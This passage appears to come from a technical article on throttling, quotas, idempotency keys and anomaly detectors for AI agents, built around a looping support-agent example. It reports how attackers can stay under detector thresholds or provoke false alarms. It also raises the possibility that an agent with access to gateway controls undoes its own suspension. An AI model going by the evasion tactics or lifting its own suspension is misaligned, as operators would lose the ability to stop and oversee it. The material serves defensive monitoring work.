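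Newer models may follow such messages more literally. In another part of the experiment, the agent's login had expired, but it had a tool for logging in again. GPT-6 Astra recovered 75% of these tasks when the message gave only the cause. When the message also told it to run a terminal command, which it couldn't do, recovery fell to 6%. Recovery for the older GPT-5.5 fell less, from 76% to 58%. Xu and Wu found that deleting such instructions before the model read them restored average recovery to 82%. They advise against doing this with rate limits, because the message would then give only the cause and most tasks would go unfinished.

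Given these results, an operator can write a different message for each kind of limit. A spike-limit refusal can identify the refused call and how long to wait. A quota refusal can state that the day's allowance is used up and that the agent should report the unfinished work to a person. The second message may end a loop early and save the operator many model calls, but it can't replace the quota, because some agents in every test tried again.

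### When nobody knows whether the action happened

When the gateway refuses an email, the request never reaches the tool, so a retry can't create a duplicate of that attempt. After a timeout, the email may already have been sent, which is why a conservative ledger counts the attempt in full. With layered retries, one attempt may time out and the next may meet a 429, and the model then receives only the 429.

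*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested what models do after a tool call times out. Its four tasks came from software work, such as creating an issue or posting a comment. A lookup after the timeout showed no result, but it could be out of date, so it ruled out none of the three possibilities in the table. The numbers show how many times the action takes place.

| What happened to the first attempt | Retry with the original key | Retry with no key or a different one | No retry |
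|---|---|---|---|
| It failed for good | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It is still running and will succeed | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| It succeeded, but the lookup is out of date | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The key in this table is an idempotency key, a label that identifies one intended action. If the provider receives two requests with the same label and content, it carries out the action only once, so a retry is safe if it reuses the original key. Without a key, a retry is justified only if the agent has proof that the first attempt failed and can't still succeed. Liu and colleagues score an unjustified retry as a mistake even if it turns out to be safe, because the agent couldn't have known that it would be.

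When the prompt explained these rules and gave the original key, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the key in all 40 trials. The researchers then added a second, useless key to the prompt. When they labelled it "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the correct key in only 10 of 40 trials and adopted the useless one in 11. When they labelled it "Alternative key string", Luna used the correct key in 39 of 40. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, chose correctly every time. The weakness may be specific to Luna, which ran without extended reasoning, but it is a good reason not to rely on the model to handle keys.

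In a second experiment, the models had no key. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry in 648 of 768 trials (84%). Under the rule above, none of those retries had enough evidence to justify it. Liu and colleagues don't count them as violations because the prompts didn't explain that a lookup could be out of date, but many real tool descriptions also leave this out. The models retried less often when "retry" came first in the list of options, though the order has nothing to do with whether a retry is safe.

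Longer tasks give an agent more chances to create duplicates. *RetryBench* cites a study called *Limbo*, in which agents could take many steps after an uncertain failure. When the first attempt succeeded late, GPT-5.6 Sol created duplicates in 65% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 25%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key created a duplicate.

The support agent's host could create a key for each intended email, for example from the case number and the type of notice, and attach it to every attempt. If the mail service honoured these keys, the parcel loop would keep running and costing money, but the customer would receive only one email. However, in *RetryBench*, the provider stores each key for only 24 hours and merges only requests with identical content, so a reworded email might get through. A fault that opened a new case for each attempt would also produce a new key each time.

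### Trading systems and the right to restart

European financial law already requires a stop that doesn't lift by itself. Firms that trade by algorithm face the same basic problem as the operator of an agent, as Knight Capital found in 2012. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires them to limit the price, value and size of orders and the number of messages they send to an exchange. Article 15(3) adds a throttle on repeated execution, which counts how many times the firm has applied a trading strategy. After a preset number of repetitions, the system is "automatically disabled until re-enabled by a designated staff member".

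The regulation leaves that number to the firm. It also doesn't require the staff member to find the cause first, or to work outside the trading desk. The rule for releasing a single blocked order is stricter as written. Article 15(6) allows a release only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify it, and a designated person must authorise it. A firm that did only what the regulation requires could therefore find it easier to restart a whole trading system than to send one oversized order.

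ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, published guidance for national supervisors in February because their practices had diverged, including on controls applied before an order is sent. The guidance also touches on the growing use of AI in algorithmic trading. Even a clearly worded rule evidently leaves room for disagreement about which controls are sufficient.

A similar throttle could disable the support agent after it sends one customer ten emails in a day. The parcel loop would reach that number in about two seconds. A cap of three emails per customer would stop the emails to that customer sooner, but the agent would keep running and could start emailing the next one. The throttle is more disruptive when it is triggered by mistake. If a talkative customer triggers it and a person needs half an hour to respond, about 60 other emails have to wait.

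Stopping the program isn't always enough. The trading rules also require a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders. The equivalent for the support agent is emptying the email queue. A firm must also be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market, so it needs a plan for the positions the algorithm leaves behind. An agent that handles refunds needs a similar plan for half-finished cases.

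The designated person matters even more with an AI agent than with a trading program, because an agent may have tools that can change settings. If the support agent could reach the gateway's controls, it might treat its own suspension as another error to fix. Permission to restart the agent should belong to an account whose login details the agent can't obtain.

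## How throttling and anomaly detection affect each other

A fault can be too slow for the support agent's limits to catch quickly. If the agent starts sending 8 emails a minute, four times its normal pace, the spike limit never blocks them, and the daily quota takes more than four hours to stop it. An anomaly detector could flag the change within minutes because it compares the agent's behaviour with its ordinary work. It makes sense to run both, but they affect each other, because a limit changes the record that the detector uses and some detectors change the limit.

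### The cumulative sum

A very simple detector would raise an alarm whenever one minute contained more than 12 emails. It would never catch a fault at 8 a minute, and it would go off when a van broke down with twelve parcels on board, because those emails come on top of the usual two. A cumulative sum avoids both problems by adding up small excesses. Once a minute, the detector updates a score S:

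S = max(0, S + x − 3)

Here x is the number of emails in that minute, and the alarm goes off when S is above 20. The 3 is an allowance slightly above the agent's normal pace of 2, so S stays at or near zero on an ordinary day. Because S can't fall below zero, a quiet night can't push it low enough to hide a fault the next morning.

At 8 emails a minute, S rises by 5 each minute. It reaches 25 in the fifth minute, after 40 emails, and the alarm goes off. The table assumes a steady pace, a starting score of zero and an unused quota.

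| Emails a minute | Alarm | Emails sent by then | When the quota alone would stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Never | – | After about 11 hours |
| 4 | Minute 21 | 84 | After 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 5 | Minute 11 | 55 | After 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 8 | Minute 5 | 40 | After 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 10 | Minute 3 | 30 | After 3 hours 20 minutes |

At 3 emails a minute the anomaly score doesn't change, so an attacker who had learned the allowance could keep the agent sending at that pace until the quota stopped it at 2,000 emails.

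When the van breaks down, the agent sends 14 emails in one minute. The detector's score, S, jumps to 11, then falls back to zero over the next 11 minutes as the agent sends emails at its normal rate. If the alarm threshold were 10 instead of 20, the detector would catch the fault that sends 8 emails a minute after 24 emails, but the van breakdown would also trigger the alarm.

The formula is a leaky bucket that holds 20 emails and drains at 3 a minute. A gateway would refuse an email that made the bucket overflow, but the detector lets it through and raises an alarm. An operator can therefore set a detector much tighter than a limit, since a false alarm takes up somebody's attention but doesn't block a customer's email as a false refusal would.

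The same method works on richer records than a count of emails. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) replaces x with a measure of how far each step of an agent's run differs from the prediction of a small program trained only on healthy runs. When an agent drifts slowly off its task, each step is still fairly predictable, so a detector that considers only the last few steps never fires. A cumulative sum detects the drift because it adds up the small deviations until they cross the threshold.

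### What a limit adds to detection

An alarm is useful only if a person or system acts on it in time. Suppose the alarm starts a check in which a language model takes two minutes to read the support agent's whole transcript. In that time, the looping agent would send 600 more emails without a limit, but only 20 with the spike limit if the bucket is already empty. The limit makes slow checks practical, including checks by people, because the agent can do little harm during the wait.

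The extra time from throttling doesn't help a detector that needs a certain number of actions. Dubey compared a detector that accumulated evidence across steps with one that judged each step alone, using 1,002 runs with deliberately introduced failures. The first caught 9 percentage points more failures when at most three steps followed the start of the failure, and 40 points more when at least nine did. If a detector needs nine emails to recognise a loop, the agent will send nine emails before it is detected, even if a rate limit slows it down.

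A limit also produces evidence for anomaly detection. The support agent's token bucket is nearly always full during ordinary work, so a refused request means that something unusual has happened. This evidence is weaker if healthy agents are often refused too.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and one of them is faulty on a given day. Suppose also that a faulty agent always hits its limit at some point that day, and that 5% of normal agents hit theirs because of broken-down vans and storms. The limits would then refuse about 50 healthy agents and one faulty one, so only about 2% of refused agents would be faulty.

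A refusal still makes a fault about twenty times as likely, raising the chance that a particular agent is faulty from 0.1% to about 2%. That justifies a quick look at 51 agents a day, but not shutting them all down.

Counting the refusals makes the evidence much stronger. An agent that tries to notify 40 customers at once gets about 20 refusals, whereas the parcel loop gets about 270 in its first minute. If one normal agent in 10,000 reached 100 refusals in a minute on a given day, about 91% of the agents that did would be faulty. An operator has to measure that rate from past logs, and it will differ between a support agent and an agent that sends newsletters. Counting refusals would not reveal the fault at 8 emails a minute, because the limit allows that rate.

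### How a limit can mask a fault

After its opening burst, the looping support agent attempts 300 emails a minute and the gateway admits 10. A log of admitted emails shows a rate typical of a busy afternoon, while a log of attempts shows 150 times the normal rate. A mail server logs only the emails that reach it, so the gateway has to log each attempt before applying the limit and record whether the email was admitted.

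Tightening the limit can disable a detector that uses admitted emails. With the present settings, the loop's opening burst of about 30 emails takes S to about 27 in the first minute, and the alarm goes off. Suppose the operator, to contain loops better, cuts the refill rate from 10 a minute to 3. The spike limit now admits at most 20 + 3T emails in any T minutes. S can never exceed the emails admitted since it was last at zero, minus 3 for each minute, so it can't exceed

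20 + 3T − 3T = 20

The detector raises an alarm only if its score exceeds 20, which will never happen, however many emails the agent attempts. A detector that counted attempted rather than admitted emails would reach a score of 297 in the first minute. In general, a cumulative sum of admitted requests can trigger an alarm only if its allowance is below the refill rate or its threshold is below the burst size.

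Attempt counts are also a flawed signal, because retries inflate them. With three layers of retries, one email to a mail server that is down can become 64 attempts. A healthy agent that sends two emails in a minute can then produce 128 attempts and set off the alarm.

The operator could instead count distinct emails, using the idempotency key that the host attaches to each intended email. That would remove the false alarm, but the parcel loop might also reuse a single key, in which case all its emails would count as one, so both counts belong in the log. When there are many attempts but few distinct emails, the operator can check whether other agents have the same trouble. If two hundred agents raise alarms in the same minute, the mail server is the most likely cause.

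Backoff has the opposite effect. Once the quota is used up, a host that waits up to 60 seconds between retries soon makes only one attempt a minute. That is half the rate of a healthy agent, so S falls by 2 a minute even though the agent is still stuck. The share of attempts the gateway refuses is a better sign here because it stays at 100%.

The damage lasts longer if the operator trains an anomaly detector on throttled records. If a loop runs unnoticed for a week at the limit of 10 emails a minute, a detector that bases its allowance on the busiest minutes of that week will set it at about 10 and treat the next loop as normal. Throttling also distorts records of legitimate work. On the day after a storm, the agent may have had 40 customers a minute to notify, but the log of admitted emails shows 10. When the operator later raises the limit for the holiday season, the detector goes off during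 every busy hour because its training records never showed the full volume of one. It is safer to train on attempts, with retries merged, from periods when the limit refused little or nothing.

### Delays that grow with suspicion

A detector can also set the limit, so that an agent slows down as its behaviour becomes stranger. Somayaji and Forrest built such a system for ordinary programs and described it in *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays* (2000). They called it pH, short for process homeostasis, after the way a living body keeps its internal state steady through many small corrections.

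pH monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the core of the operating system, for example to open a file. For each program, it learns which calls normally occur within a few steps of one another. A call counts as anomalous if it occurs near another call in a combination that is missing from this profile. pH counts the anomalies among the program's last 128 calls and delays every call by an amount that doubles with each anomaly. With the setting that Somayaji and Forrest used in their tests, n anomalies lead to a delay of 0.04 × 2ⁿ seconds.

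| Anomalies in the last 128 calls | Delay to each call |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 seconds |
| 4 | 0.64 seconds |
| 8 | 10 seconds |
| 12 | 2.7 minutes |
| 18 | 2.9 hours |

One odd call causes a delay too short to notice, and the delay disappears once the program has made 128 more calls without another odd one. A cluster of odd calls brings the program almost to a halt. Because the delay grows exponentially with the number of recent odd calls, the same rule covers both cases without a fixed threshold for declaring an attack.

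Somayaji and Forrest tested pH on three attacks that give an intruder full control of a machine. An attack through the mail program sendmail caused 47 anomalies in one process, and the delays lasted at least two hours, which effectively stopped the attack. The other two attacks, through a remote-login program, caused only four or five anomalies each, and delays slowed the intruder's session but didn't prevent the break-in. To stop them, pH had to block the suspicious program from starting another program. Delays work against an attack that needs many unusual steps, but a good attack may need only a few.

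Monitoring every call added little running time, lengthening a large software build by about 4% and a search through the whole file system by almost 10%.

The false alarms were more troublesome. On the researchers' own computers, pH slowed down desktop clocks and battery monitors when someone moved a window. Delays to the program that controls the display could freeze a user's whole session. These programs make so many repetitive calls that pH soon treated its record of them as complete, although it had never recorded what happens when the user does something different. A support agent that looks up 5,000 orders on one quiet morning could likewise cause a detector to treat its profile as complete too early. Somayaji and Forrest suggested considering time as well as the number of calls when deciding whether a profile is ready.

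A delay suits an uncertain alarm because a mistaken delay does little harm. Security products of the time could already terminate programs and block whole networks, but Somayaji and Forrest observed that administrators could rarely use these responses because the risk of cutting off a legitimate user was too high. If the company with 1,000 agents stopped each refused agent for half an hour until a person had looked at it, 50 healthy agents would each send about 60 emails late, a total of 3,000 late emails a day to catch one faulty agent.

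If the gateway instead slowed refused agents to 3 emails a minute, the healthy ones could keep up their normal pace of 2 a minute once they had worked through their backlog. The faulty one would send about 90 emails in the next half hour instead of 300. The delay also leaves time for a better check, as Somayaji and Forrest noted, and the result of that check can justify stopping the agent completely. They suggested killing any program that pH had delayed for 30 minutes or more, in case an attacker was willing to wait.

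### Feedback and provoked alarms

A limit that depends on a detector can oscillate. Suppose the support agent has 8 customers a minute to notify after a storm. S reaches 25 in the fifth minute, and the gateway cuts the limit to 2 emails a minute until S falls to 20. If the detector counts admitted emails, S falls by 1 a minute, so the gateway restores the limit after five minutes. The agent sends 8 emails in the next minute, S returns to 25, and the cycle repeats. The agent sends 18 emails every six minutes, an average of 3 a minute, so the detector's allowance has become the agent's real limit, although nobody chose it for that purpose.

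If the detector counts attempts, the slowdown may never end, because it causes retries that add to the count that set off the alarm. Each minute the gateway admits 2 emails and refuses 6. If the host tries each refused email four times, the detector counts 26 attempts instead of 8, and S rises by 23 a minute instead of 5.

Somayaji and Forrest recorded a case in which blocking a program produced more anomalies. When pH stopped a remote-login attack from starting a new program, the attack code kept retrying in a tight loop, and each pass added three anomalies. This feedback was harmless because the program was under attack. To prevent it from affecting a healthy agent, operators can end a slowdown by a rule that doesn't depend on the anomaly score, such as human review or a second check, and keep the reduced limit above the agent's normal pace.

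An attacker can exploit such a system by provoking alarms. Somayaji and Forrest warned that someone could trigger unusual but harmless behaviour in a program so that pH would slow it down. An attacker could do the same to the support agent by writing in as a customer. Seven fake inquiries a minute, each of which gets a reply, would raise the agent's pace from 2 to 9 emails a minute. This would set off the alarm in the fourth minute, so 28 messages would be enough to slow the service for everyone.

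The operator can reduce this risk by keeping a separate score for each customer or account, so that only whoever causes the traffic is delayed. This fails if the attacker has many accounts. Setting a minimum rate for delayed traffic helps in either case, because it limits how much a false alarm can slow that traffic.

Stronger responses to anomalies give an attacker more to gain by provoking alarms. In *Bounded Autonomy*, a serious enough anomaly suspends the agent's current subtask, and the agent can continue only by drawing on the shared recovery pool. Because the host allows only three recoveries, an attacker who can provoke a fourth alarm may be able to end the task.

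An attacker can also try to change what the detector treats as normal. If pH recorded enough scattered anomalies for one program, it accepted the new behaviour as normal, which saved administrators from repeated alarms about updated software. Somayaji and Forrest advised setting this threshold below 10 anomalies on a newly installed system and raising it to at least 20 later, so that pH wouldn't learn to treat attacks as normal. pH also discarded what it was learning whenever more than 12 of the last 128 system calls were anomalous. A detector for agents needs some rule of this kind, because agents' work changes too, and a slow attack will look much like a change in the work.

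### The virus throttle

Two years after pH, *Throttling Viruses* (Williamson, 2002) proposed a limit that also serves as a detector. Williamson observed that an infected computer tries to connect to as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, while a healthy one makes fewer connections, mostly to machines it has contacted recently. He therefore limited only connections to new machines.

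*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a working throttle. It keeps a list of the five machines contacted most recently and lets connections to them through immediately. When the list is full, connections to any other machine wait in a queue, and the throttle releases those to one machine each second. If the queue reaches 100, the throttle blocks all further connections. The throttle took a quarter of a second to stop Nimda, a worm that had spread across the internet in 2001, and only one connection got out before then.

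The queue's length is itself a cumulative sum. If a worm attempts v connections a second and the throttle releases one, the queue grows by v − 1 a second and should reach 100 after 100/(v − 1) seconds. The measurements Williamson and three colleagues published in the antivirus magazine Virus Bulletin in March 2003 come very close to this formula.

| Attempts a second by a test worm | Predicted time to stop | Measured time to stop | Connections that got through |
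|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 seconds | 106.1 seconds | 104 |
| 5 | 25 seconds | 26.5 seconds | 25 |
| 10 | 11.1 seconds | 11.2 seconds | 11 |
| 20 | 5.3 seconds | 5.4 seconds | 5 |
| 100 | 1.0 seconds | 0.9 seconds | 1 |

A faster worm reaches fewer machines before the throttle stops it. But a worm that contacts only one new machine a second never builds up a queue, so it could reach 86,400 machines in a day. The HP researchers acknowledged that the throttle would not stop slow viruses, and left them to other defences.

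Legitimate users hardly noticed the throttle. In a two-month trial with three users, 97.8% of more than 80,000 connections went through without delay, and the longest delay was five seconds. The queue never held more than five connections, far below the 100 that would trigger the block. Twycross and Williamson also credit delaying connections instead of dropping them, which makes a wrong guess about normal behaviour almost harmless. Delaying even let them count retries as separate connections.

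Few agents offer such a clean separation between normal and suspicious traffic. For email, the HP researchers suggested a list of about 20 recent addresses and one new address every ten minutes. The support agent writes to about two new customers a minute, so its queue would grow by 1.9 a minute and reach 100 within an hour on a normal day. The parcel loop would pass freely, because it keeps writing to a customer who is already on the list. Williamson's rule works against worms because they need new contacts to spread. An operator has to find the equivalent suspicious pattern for each agent, which for the support agent is repeated messages to the same customer.

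Malicious software had already begun to switch off antivirus programs, so the HP researchers looked for ways to move the throttle off the infected machine and into the network. Agents need a separate gateway because they too could switch off a throttle on their own machine. On a test network of 16 machines, Nimda couldn't spread when every machine had a throttle, but throttling only half of them did little to slow it.

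### A growth alarm with hard limits behind it

Zhang and colleagues studied attacks through tool results and showed how retained results multiply an agent's costs. They also tested an alarm and fixed limits side by side. Their defence has four gates, each of which can stop the session before the next model call. The table shows the middle of three settings.

| Gate | What stops the session |
|---|---|
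| Size | An input above 20,000 tokens, or 50,000 tokens over the session |
| Growth | An input more than 10,000 tokens longer than the previous one, or longer by both 2,000 tokens and three times the first input |
| Depth | More than 5 rounds of tool calls in a row, 3 calls in one round or 15 calls in total |
| Cost | More than $0.10 spent |

The growth gate is a very simple anomaly detector. It compares each input with the previous one and with the first, and it learns nothing from past sessions. Size, depth and cost are ordinary volume limits.

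When Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks, the growth gate acted first in 40 of them and stopped them, and the size gate stopped the other. They also tested one example of each of their six types of attack with the gates switched off one at a time. Without the growth gate, four of the attacks ran until the fourth to sixth round instead of the second, and the stealth attack ran until the fifth instead of the third. In those five attacks, 4 to 15 times as much of the cost got through. The attack that moves between tools was unaffected. Removing any one of the other gates did not change when the five attacks ended.

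A fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens also stopped all six attacks, but later than the growth alarm did. On average, the ceiling took effect at round 4.67 and let through 26.1% of the cost, while the alarm took effect at round 2.33 and let through 5.1%. The alarm's figures are for a variant that Zhang and colleagues adjusted after the main test. The original rule let through 4.13%.

They adjusted the rule because of false alarms. The original rule stopped 2 of 1,050 harmless sessions, both of which began with a very short prompt that made ordinary growth look enormous. The adjusted rule stopped none, but its designers had already seen those two sessions, so the result is weaker evidence than it appears. The fixed ceiling also stopped none, without any adjustment.

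A false-alarm rate of 2 in 1,050 is very good. If one session in 1,000 were under attack and the alarm always caught it, about a third of alarms would be real, compared with 2% of the refused agents in the earlier example. The harmless sessions came from 210 prompts the researchers wrote, with simulated tool results and at most eight rounds each, so longer and messier work could well set off more alarms.

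An attacker who has learned the thresholds can stay below the growth alarm. Zhang and colleagues tested this with seven sequences, one of them deliberately conspicuous. In another, a large first prompt kept the ratio low, and each input was 9,999 tokens longer than the last, just within the 10,000 that the growth gate allows. The size gate stopped that sequence at the third round, after it had cost $0.103. The depth gate stopped others that grew slowly or spread their calls over several tools, and the cost gate stopped one that relied on long outputs. None cost more than $0.105.

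Avoiding the alarm therefore raised the attacker's yield only to about the cost limit. The alarm reduces the loss from attacks that don't account for it, and the hard limits cap the loss when attacks are designed to avoid it. The sequences were calculated offline, but the comparison with fixed thresholds would work the same way with a live model.

The hard limits disrupted legitimate work the most. The depth gate stopped all 60 harmless workflows of 8 to 12 steps at the sixth round, because they needed more rounds than it allows. The gate only counts rounds, so it stops long tasks as well as loops.

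Zhang and colleagues then let the detector decide when the depth limit applies, so that a session with little growth may continue beyond five rounds. The revised gate interrupted none of the 60 workflows, and the defence still stopped all 41 attacks. However, the researchers had used those same workflows to design the revision. The revision also gives a slow-growing attack more rounds, until the size or cost gate ends it. The unchanged $0.10 cost limit still stopped 7 of the 60 workflows.

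To ease the cost limit, Zhang and colleagues tried releasing money in stages. A session started with $0.10 and could get up to $0.16 in total once the host confirmed that certain milestones were complete. The agent's own reports of progress didn't count. In a test on 24 tasks, agents completed 22 with staged budgets and 13 with a fixed $0.10. All nine tasks that the fixed limit interrupted had passed nine of their ten milestones, so the operator had paid for nearly the whole job and got nothing. But the staged budget was also up to six cents larger, and as Zhang and colleagues point out, the test can't separate the benefit of checking progress from the benefit of the extra money.

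### Detectors for agents' tool calls

Several research groups published more elaborate detectors in 2026. *TrajAD* (2026) trains a specialised language model to check an agent's run and halt the run before the next step when it finds an anomaly. Its targets include infinite loops and redundant actions that look plausible one at a time, as in the parcel loop. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) compares the requirements of such detectors. TrajAD needs labelled examples and a model call for each check. Another detector, MindGuard, identifies poisoned tools with an average precision of 94–99%, but it needs access to the internals of the agent's model, which a company that rents its model from a provider doesn't have.

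Research on detecting anomalies in an agent's execution is clearly still new. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review from August, found no method in the literature it covered that directly tackles such anomalies, although TrajAD had appeared in February and another detector in January.

A detector can score well on a balanced test set and still raise mostly false alarms if anomalies are rare in use. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) reports a detector that takes 32 milliseconds per check, 17 to 27 times faster than using a language model. Its F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies it catches with the share of its alarms that are real, is 0.88 to 0.94 on balanced test sets. If both shares were 90% on a set that was half anomalies, the detector would flag 10% of normal runs. If only one run in 1,000 were faulty,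 fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. An alarm from such a detector could reasonably trigger throttling or a second check, but it would be a poor reason to end a task.

Dubey's detector takes far less time to run, about a fifth of a millisecond per step. It was fairly good at recognising loops, catching between 48% and 100% of them across nine collections of real agent runs. It caught between 17% and 100% of cases in which tool errors piled up. It did worst when the content of a tool result was wrong but the agent behaved normally, and it caught at most 20% of cases in one such category.

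A second check can make up for some of these gaps, but only if the operator combines it sensibly with the detector. Dubey had a language model judge the same kinds of failure. The judge caught every agent that had drifted from its goal but only 18% of those working from corrupted context. The detector caught all the agents with corrupted context. If the operator stopped an agent only when both checks flagged it, most agents with corrupted context would keep running. It is safer to let the detector slow the agent on its own and use the judge to decide what happens next.

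Simple factual checks sometimes did better than either. One program used the tool results an agent had received to recompute the total the agent reported. It caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the statistical detector caught 54% and raised false alarms on 17%. For the support agent, a similar check would compare the number of emails sent about a parcel with the number of events in its delivery record.

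Dubey also tested rolling the agent back instead of stopping it. When the alarm went off, the host returned the agent to the last step at which it had gathered facts and ran it again from there. This recovered 45% of failed runs, compared with 16% for simply trying again. Rolling back suits an agent that is still researching or calculating, but if the agent has already sent 40 emails, it doesn't unsend them.

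The detector's most serious weakness for an operator is that it can fail when the agents' model changes. Dubey calibrated it on agents running Qwen 2.5, then tested it on the same tasks with Llama 3.1. It did little better than chance at ranking failed runs above healthy ones, and it raised false alarms on 75% of the healthy runs. After recalibration on the new model's healthy runs, it ranked a failed run above a healthy one about 88% of the time. A company that switches its agents to a new model may have no useful alarm until it has collected enough healthy runs to recalibrate. If the detector also sets the limits, it would slow down most healthy agents after the switch, so the operator should return to fixed limits until recalibration is finished.
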